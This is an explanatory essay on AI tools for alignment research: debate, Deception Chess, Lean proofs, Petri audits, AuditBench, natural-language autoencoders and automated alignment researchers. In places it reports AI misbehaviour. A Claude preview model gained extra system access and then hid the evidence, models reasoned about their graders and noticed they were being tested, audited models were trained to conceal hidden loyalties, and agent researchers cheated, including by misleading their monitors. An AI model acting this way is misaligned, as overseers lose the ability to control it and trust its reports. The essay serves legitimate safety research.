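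In a debate over the engineers' argument, the attacking model would have good reason to look up the records, point out that honest models make mistakes, and mention misleading answers. It would also argue that a deceptive model might lie only when nobody can check. The defender could reply that there is no evidence this model can tell which questions people can check. The judge would then have to decide how likely that is. The debate would have found the crux, but the engineers would be no better able to resolve it than before.

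### Advisers who lie

In debate, each model earns its reward by winning, but a researcher may have to take advice without knowing what the advisers want. Zane (2023) tested this situation in *Deception Chess*, using volunteers from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. A weak player played against a chess program while three stronger players gave advice. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The weak player represented a person getting advice on alignment from AI systems that might be deceptive.

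The weak player won the first game, which took about two and a half hours. This was encouraging, but at the end the player was 70 per cent confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended a bad queen move. A dishonest adviser called it a plot and argued for another move, which turned out to be the best available. Later the player rejected a sound suggestion from Zane because it looked suspicious. The dishonest advisers had also given mostly good advice in the first half to win the player's trust, which left them fewer chances to do harm.

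In the second game, the weak player was a beginner, and the advisers were much stronger than those in the first. The dishonest advisers won. With time running out, one of them suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but the beginner took it anyway and the position collapsed. The beginner could follow only a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and it was harder for the honest one to show why the others were wrong.

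The beginner had also misread chess notation several times and believed there was only one liar. Some readers thought this spoiled the test. Others replied that people make elementary mistakes in alignment research too, and that good advisers should be able to prevent them.

Two games are far too few to show how often people can recognise bad advice, and the organiser never ran a third. But a larger gap in ability probably makes oversight harder. In a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues cite, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

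One reader suggested a faster version of the chess test that would use single positions where strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't. Players also couldn't judge advisers by how their earlier suggestions turned out, and alignment researchers may not be able to do that either.

### Measuring judgement without an answer key

To use models to criticise or judge arguments about alignment, researchers need to know how well the models do it. This is hard to measure because many alignment questions have no agreed answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) avoids this problem by rating arguments instead of conclusions. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can often agree that an objection to it is serious.

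The researchers rate each objection on several scales, including how central its target is to the original argument and how much damage it does. In one example, four people rated an objection to a voting system, and their overall scores fell between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. They could agree about that objection without agreeing on which voting system is best.

Another example is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters scored this objection almost zero, because the premise only reports what someone believes. A better objection is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that her beliefs about what people ought to do are true. Claude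 Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. An engineer relying on this model as a critic could have rejected the wrong premise.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a combined score, 60 per cent of which comes from a larger version of this dataset. Two other tests contribute 20 per cent each. One measures whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should never rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone.

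The other test covers decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. It uses situations in which someone can predict the model's choice or the model deals with near copies of itself. Experts disagree about what to do in some of these situations. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and a separate set of 130 about a model's attitudes. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 correctly.

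Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest realistic score is about 91, because human ratings vary and even an excellent judge would get only about 85 on the rated arguments (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the limit on rated arguments in about a year.

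A model could score highly and still be wrong about alignment, because its answers could be consistent but mistaken. It could also answer questions about copies of itself correctly without being able to tell whether another model is deceptive. Its score on the rated arguments depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461. In the earlier version, models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak objections, while the researchers' long objections were almost always strong, so a model could do well partly by recognising who wrote each objection. Once models judge arguments as well as the raters do, agreement with the raters can no longer show whether the models have improved further.

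## Tools for mathematics and formal proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof is valid, so mathematicians don't need raters to judge arguments written in a language it can check. One proof assistant, Lean, is also a programming language in which people or AI models write theorems and proofs. Language models can now prove new theorems in Lean, so researchers could in principle give them the mathematical parts of alignment theory.

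### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a short theorem as an example: if *x* is at least −1, then *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative. In Lean, the theorem and a proof could look like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
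  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces a real number *x*, gives the name *h* to the assumption that *x* is at least −1, and then makes the claim. The other lines are the proof:

1. The polynomial equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A small algebra program called "ring" proves this by multiplying out.
2. Lean replaces the polynomial with its factored form.
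3. A square is never negative, *x* + 1 is not negative because *x* is at least −1, and the product of two numbers that aren't negative isn't negative either.

Lean expands these instructions into a long chain of elementary steps. Its kernel, a small program, then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the chain if any step is wrong. Nobody therefore has to trust the algebra program, or the person or model that wrote the proof.

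However, the kernel checks only the proof written in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of this theorem in mathematical English. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was correct.

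Lean also can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *x* − *y* is at least zero for all natural numbers *x* and *y*, which is false under ordinary subtraction.

These problems also affect major results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time, and published a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code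 contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. Their result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones. A mathematician can still compare a one-line theorem with its Lean version, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

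### Mathematics done with a mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system designed to work under a mathematician's direction. The mathematician first agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent. Other agents then search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs, and reviewing agents send drafts back when they find mistakes. The system writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and does not check them in Lean.

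One early user, Lackenby, tried a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing some of its elements and the equations they satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one equation makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, found a gap in it and marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, noticed a clever strategy and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes, which he generalised, adding examples.

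Another user, Bérczi, gave the system several conjectures about a family of coefficients, along with a note on the background and possible methods. The system's calculations showed that one conjecture was false for *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 but seemed to hold for larger values, so it revised the statement and proposed a proof. In all, it produced proposed proofs of two of his conjectures, which people were still checking when Zheng and colleagues published.

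A third user, Rezchikov, obtained a lemma that held up under careful checking. He also valued a failed approach, because he learned quickly from the system that it would not work, and he thought he could easily have spent a week on it himself.

These mathematicians spent less effort writing proofs and more on posing questions, supplying background and recognising what was worth keeping in a failed attempt. Lackenby thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area. Bérczi said using it well takes skill, and expected this skill to make a big difference between mathematicians.

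Google chose which cases to publish, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Nobody compared these mathematicians with similar ones working without the system, so the augmentation effect is unknown. Lackenby's case looks like synergy, but the system might have filled the gap itself on another attempt.

The reviewing agents can also fail. Zheng and colleagues report that the system occasionally rewrites a flawed argument until these agents can no longer find the flaw, and people can have trouble finding it too. Lean would reject such an argument, but someone would first have to translate it into Lean's language.

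### Mathematics done without one

Google's system can also work unattended. Epoch AI gave it 48 very hard problems with known answers from the FrontierMath Tier 4 collection. The system solved 23 of them, or 48 per cent, a record at the time. The language model it is built on had scored 19 per cent, though with less computing.

Open problems are a more direct test of whether AI can produce new mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose these as especially interesting and difficult. An AI model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, within 72 hours and a budget of $300.

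Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at these five problems.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
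| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Most of the other 63 problems also had two to five failed attempts each.

These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. The paper cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain, so the Lean version had to include a full proof of it.

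Fixed tests like this one also address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI successes but not failures. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems and had thirty experts referee the written proofs. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten. Expert referees can credit arguments that are hard to formalise, but they have to repeat the work for every new system.

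OpenAI's release of 6 October was far larger. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem and the results are correct, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof.

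Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs might contain serious errors. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

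Readability was another problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. With a Lean proof, he could be sure the result was true, but he would still not know why.

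These mathematicians had no part in finding the proofs and began work only once the results arrived. An independent advisory group of mathematicians called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. OpenAI later claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians could not start checking it.

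### Theorems about alignment

Agent foundations is a branch of alignment theory that tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make choices. It has no publicly known AI-assisted results close to this scale, so most of the evidence on how useful these tools might be comes from other areas of mathematics.

One of the closest examples comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires and provides much of the mathematical case for debate. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could work out what it means. If the disproof is correct, any theorem that assumes the hypothesis loses its support. An AI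 system could similarly help alignment researchers by disproving an assumption behind one of their safety arguments, though they would still have to work out which conclusions hold without it.

AI tools could also expose weaknesses in definitions. Suppose a researcher defines a system as honest if every answer it gives matches what it has worked out internally. A model with a proof assistant could prove that a system which never answers is honest by this definition. The researcher might then add that the system must answer every question. But a person or a model would still have to notice that the definition doesn't address misleading answers, and define them mathematically.

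The Erdős test avoids this difficulty because people fix the statements in advance. Its checker compares every definition a theorem relies on with a trusted copy, because a model could otherwise redefine a term to make the theorem trivially true. Alignment researchers have no trusted definition of honesty, and finding one is the operationalisation work that Wentworth considers the bottleneck.

As Wentworth complains, a theorem prover can reject his definition but can't show how close it was to being right. The result is the same whether the definition lacks one condition or is wrong throughout. Often he wouldn't even learn that the definition was wrong. When Astra failed on an Erdős problem, for example, it had found neither a proof nor a disproof, and the problem remained open.

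The examples from Google's system show that language models can partly remedy this. Lackenby received a failed proof with a description of the gap, and Bérczi learned that his conjecture failed in two particular cases. Both results gave some indication of how close the attempt had come.

But both mathematicians already knew what they wanted to prove. Bérczi could exclude *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 and still have nearly the same conjecture. If a model repairs a theorem about deception by excluding the cases where the theorem fails, it might exclude true but misleading answers. The theorem would be provable, but it wouldn't cover one of the things researchers worry about.

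### Matching a problem to known mathematics

One reader of Wentworth's essay proposed an "intelligent applied-math wiki" to help researchers find existing mathematics. A researcher would describe a problem informally, and the tool would suggest possible definitions and point to fields that study something similar. The reader argued that learning enough mathematics to do this unaided takes many years, and that any particular piece of it is unlikely to be useful.

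The developers of infra-Bayesianism had partly reinvented a field called imprecise probability, which lets a person assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and someone knows only that between 30 and 60 are red. A cautious person could value a bet by its worst case. A bet that pays £1 if the next ball is red is then worth 30p, and one that pays £1 if it isn't is worth 40p. With a single probability, the two values would add up to £1. Here they add up to 70p, and the missing 30p reflects what the person doesn't know.

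Infra-Bayesianism also works with sets of probabilities and worst cases. Another reader agreed that much of the mathematics alignment researchers need already exists, but objected that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general than imprecise probability. If so, a tool that answered "this is imprecise probability" would have saved infra-Bayesianism's developers some work, but might have led them to stop too early. A more useful tool would also identify which parts of the problem the known theory does not cover.

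AI systems are already good at a simpler version of this task. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The claim embarrassed OpenAI, but finding those papers was useful. Tao thought at the time that literature search was among the most valuable uses of AI in mathematics, particularly where authors use inconsistent terms.

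Those problems, however, were already stated mathematically. An alignment researcher might start with a vague worry that a model answers truthfully only when someone can check. Several branches of mathematics might be relevant, but each would probably leave out part of the worry, and the researcher would have to judge whether that part mattered.

Researchers could test the tool on ideas that others had reinvented. The tool would be given only the early notes, and experts would judge whether it identified the existing field and where the ideas differed from it. The examples would have to be recent or unpublished, because a model may have been trained on later discussions that pointed out the connection.

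### Choosing what to prove

Once someone has fixed the statement, anyone can check a formal proof of it without trusting whoever produced the proof. For some Erdős problems, the search for a proof may already be entering the stage that chess has reached, where a human adds nothing to the machine's play.

People usually do arithmetic to answer a question from outside mathematics, such as what a bill comes to or where a planet will be. Mathematicians have to choose what to prove from an endless supply of true statements, most of which interest no one. Lean's proof checking doesn't help them choose, because it would accept a proof that 1,001 + 1 = 1,002 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture.

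Mathematicians therefore rely on taste, which they find hard to make precise. Bloom calls his choice of 68 problems personal and expects that any other mathematician would have produced a different list. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant. He might have found about as few relevant among thirty papers by people, so this doesn't show that the model has worse taste.

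A good question can also be valuable for the work it leads to. In 2019, Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture they could not prove. Brian rated it "moderately interesting". An AI system later solved it, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* says Brian plans to publish the solution, perhaps with further work based on the AI's ideas.

AI models may also have started generating research questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected an OpenAI model had generated some of the questions it answered. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specialised or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

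If a machine chooses a dull question in pure mathematics, people lose some time and money. In alignment, a company could conclude that a deceptive system is safe because of a correct theorem based on a poor definition of honesty, and it would find the theorem more convincing because the proof had been checked in Lean.

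## Tools for running experiments and looking inside models

A company about to release a model needs to know what that particular model does, which a theorem about a definition of honesty doesn't show. Researchers mostly find out by experiment. They test the model in many situations or examine the numbers it computes as it runs. Other AI models can now do much of this work, and in some studies they also choose which methods to test.

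### Auditing one model with another

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free program that uses two AI models to test a third, called the target. An audit runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", a paragraph of ordinary English that describes a situation and what to look for. In one example, a hospital asks the target to review a patient's case. The files include a memo saying that managers shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the target has a chance to switch off the monitoring.
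2. An auditor model plays everyone and everything else. It writes the target's instructions, the user's messages and the output of any software the target tries to use. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something different.
3. A judge model picks out revealing passages from the conversation, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
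4. The researcher reads the most interesting conversations and revises the seed instruction.

In a pilot, five auditor models each ran 111 seed instructions on 14 targets, for a total of 7,770 conversations. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 1,300 hours to read them all.

Petri's developers once spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on whether models depend on their written reasoning. Months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, though some of the saving came from already knowing what they wanted. Petri sped up building the experiment, which Wentworth considers a fast step. People still had to do the slow step of coming up with ideas, because Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions, though better at producing variations on a person's idea.

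One finding from 2025 shows how the work was divided between researchers and Petri. In some audits, target models acting as a company's agent found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders. Researchers read the conversations, thought of four factors that might explain this, and had Petri vary them. Targets were more likely to report wrongdoing when they were working independently and when the company's leaders were involved. But some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though this was harmless according to the files. Anthropic concluded that the models were partly responding to narrative patterns. A researcher who only counted the reports might have attributed them all to moral principle.

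### How far to trust an audit

When the same judge model scored conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough for deciding which conversations to read. Some judges may also be biased towards models from their own developer, since GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with people's. It used a companion program that measures how often a target shows one chosen behaviour. Across 40 conversations that people had scored by hand, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The researchers also gave ordinary models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. The program separated nine of the ten from the same model without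 the instructions. In the tenth case, the instructions told the model to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so about as often.

Those models were not trying to hide anything. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and then not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

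| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "steering", which alters the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes varied texts for the hidden model to continue | 58.0% |

Adding a tool often made the investigator worse. Petri's conversations pointed to some behaviours that chatting tended to miss. The investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 without it. But the investigator recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 60 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". An agent may neglect a tool, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or have the right evidence and not see what it implies.

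People may use such evidence better than a small model does, but the experiment did not test this. Petri was also limited to its standard seed instructions, which were not written for these behaviours. More worryingly for the 58 per cent result, the helper model was most useful with targets that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the gain disappeared with targets that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. Those targets are probably the closest to a model that is good at hiding.

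A capable model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Petri's simulated users gave clues, such as using the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that rejects implausible messages before the target sees them, and people rewrote the seed instructions. With both changes, Claude models remarked on being tested less often, with a median drop of 47 per cent. Nobody knows how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicions. The new scenarios also hid temptations among more routine material, and some targets seem to have behaved better only because they didn't notice the temptations.

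Later versions draw more on real use. According to Anthropic, an addition to Petri 3.0 tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has when deployed. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting each audit from a recording of a real coding session.

### Putting a model's internal states into words

An audit tests a model's behavior, and a deceptive model may behave well during one. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each word. The probe in the deception project checks these numbers for one property chosen in advance, while newer tools describe them in ordinary language.

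One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles (2025)* describes oracles that can answer questions quite unlike those in their training. It is hard to know when to trust their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation (2026)* found that an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, a problem already known in ordinary language models.

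*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that learns to describe activations in words without being given correct descriptions. One model turns an activation into words, and a second tries to recover the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for minimizing the average squared difference between the original and recovered activations.

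For instance, suppose an activation has only two numbers, 0.9 and −0.4. If a vague description leads the second model to guess 0.7 and −0.2, the error is (0.2² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.04. If a more informative description leads it to guess 0.9 and −0.3, the error is (0² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.005. The first model therefore learns to write descriptions that carry information about the activation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports two discoveries that these descriptions made possible. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where it seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its answer, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system, then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the removal as an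 attempt to avoid detection, while someone who saw only the model's actions might have taken it for routine tidying.

To measure what the descriptions add, Bazzani and Mossing tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on facts it could not reliably state, such as an essay writer's native language. They asked about each fact in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still by reading the text, so a researcher with access to a stronger model doesn't need the tool for facts like these.

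The tool did less well at explaining why a model had made a mistake. One test gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the tool's descriptions were supposed to show whether the mark had misled it. Performance on this test improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' improvements to the tool helped. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

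Training can also reward descriptions that don't help researchers. A description that repeats the original text might let the second model recover the activation very well while giving a researcher no new information. As training went on, recovery kept improving, but the descriptions included less of the reasoning behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by adding a short final phase of training, in which a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could also only check claims against the text, whereas an auditor needs claims about hidden reasoning. Accuracy on the first kind is encouraging but doesn't establish accuracy on the second, and training for honesty has the same difficulty.

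An unreliable description can still help the engineers who want to know whether their model's code has a back door. If a description mentions one, they can look for it in the code, and a false alarm wastes some of their time. If no description mentions one, they have learned much less.

### The case for automating the researcher

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product for alignment", a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. People could then use its work to align more capable systems, without having to solve the whole problem themselves. The plan depends on research being easier for people to judge than to produce. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever set a new team at OpenAI the goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

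This plan's weak point is that judging work is easier than doing it only for some tasks, and Leike's later distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks helps identify which. Citing a 2025 post by Leike, Bowkis and colleagues write that there has been minimal progress in getting agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably.

The first studies therefore gave agents problems with a score. Wen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, used weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. This stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, a weak model might get 60 per cent of questions right, and a strong model 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered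 half the gap, (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60).

Agents can try one training method after another to raise this score. They can also raise it by cheating, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that automated researchers are prone to this. Even a high score doesn't show whether a weak model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a human supervisor.

### Ten failures in 48 hours

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten problems that already had public tests.

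| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
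| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated alignment researchers, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on a small open model with between about two and seven billion parameters. Each repeated the following loop for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

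1. It read the survey, its notes and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result, so that it couldn't change its explanation afterwards.
3. Monitor models checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers, and compared the code with the paper.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
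5. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and rejected it if it had clearly harmed the model's general ability.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, the method has achieved half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a low share on one test reduces the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average, and a share of zero makes the overall score zero. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

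The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Each winning method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and Petri measured less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

These improvements were partial. On sycophancy, two runs with the full set-up achieved 23 and 29 per cent of the possible gain. The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is close to an approach already prominent in the literature. Requiring greater novelty gave a better result in Petri for power seeking but a worse one for sycophancy.

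In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what Leike had in mind, since a current model helps to align its successor. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it reached 65 per cent in a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise that score, whereas the released model's training served many other purposes.

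### Why the human comparison is uneven

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people had to propose methods without seeing how they performed, while the agents could try a method, look at its score and revise it. If the agents' roughly 150 methods were spread evenly over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 by the time they overtook the best human idea. The people had about four ideas per failure, with one attempt at each. So the result doesn't show that an agent's first idea is better than an experienced researcher's.

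The agents' final score is also the highest of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. If all 150 methods were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high on average. With four human ideas, each averaged over three runs, the highest would be only about 2 points too high, so this bias alone would give the agents a lead of about 6 points. The bias is smaller when methods differ in quality, and the agents' success on unseen tests shows that their gains were not all luck. But the bias makes the size of their lead over people hard to interpret.

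A fairer trial would let experienced researchers run experiments for the same 48 hours, then test everyone's chosen method again on fresh data. It would cost far more, because eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Five agents cost $960 over 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, plus the computing. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

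### Starting from a human idea

The same study tested whether human direction helps the agents. In 30 runs, the agent began with one of the human ideas. It had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it before it could abandon it for something better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups ended with similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

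Human ideas that an agent developed did better than human ideas tested as they stood, but the agents did as well without a human idea. In the terms used for human–AI teams, the augmentation effect was positive and synergy was about zero.

The finding applies to a single suggestion, made before the agents searched through many methods for the one that scored highest on fixed tests. A poor starting point does little harm when the agent can discard it after a few hours, and a good one adds little if the agent would have found something equivalent anyway. The experiment did not include a researcher who read the results as they arrived and could notice if the agents had misunderstood the problem.

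Human judgement also shaped the other group's work. People had chosen the failures, tests and rules for both groups, and the agents in both had read the same survey of mostly human research. The deception tests, for example, penalise a model for statements that contradict its internal knowledge. A model that misleads people with true statements could still score well, and trying more training methods would not reveal this gap in the tests.

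### Agents that cheat

The agents submitted 1,601 methods, and later monitoring found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its failure, and none became a reported method.

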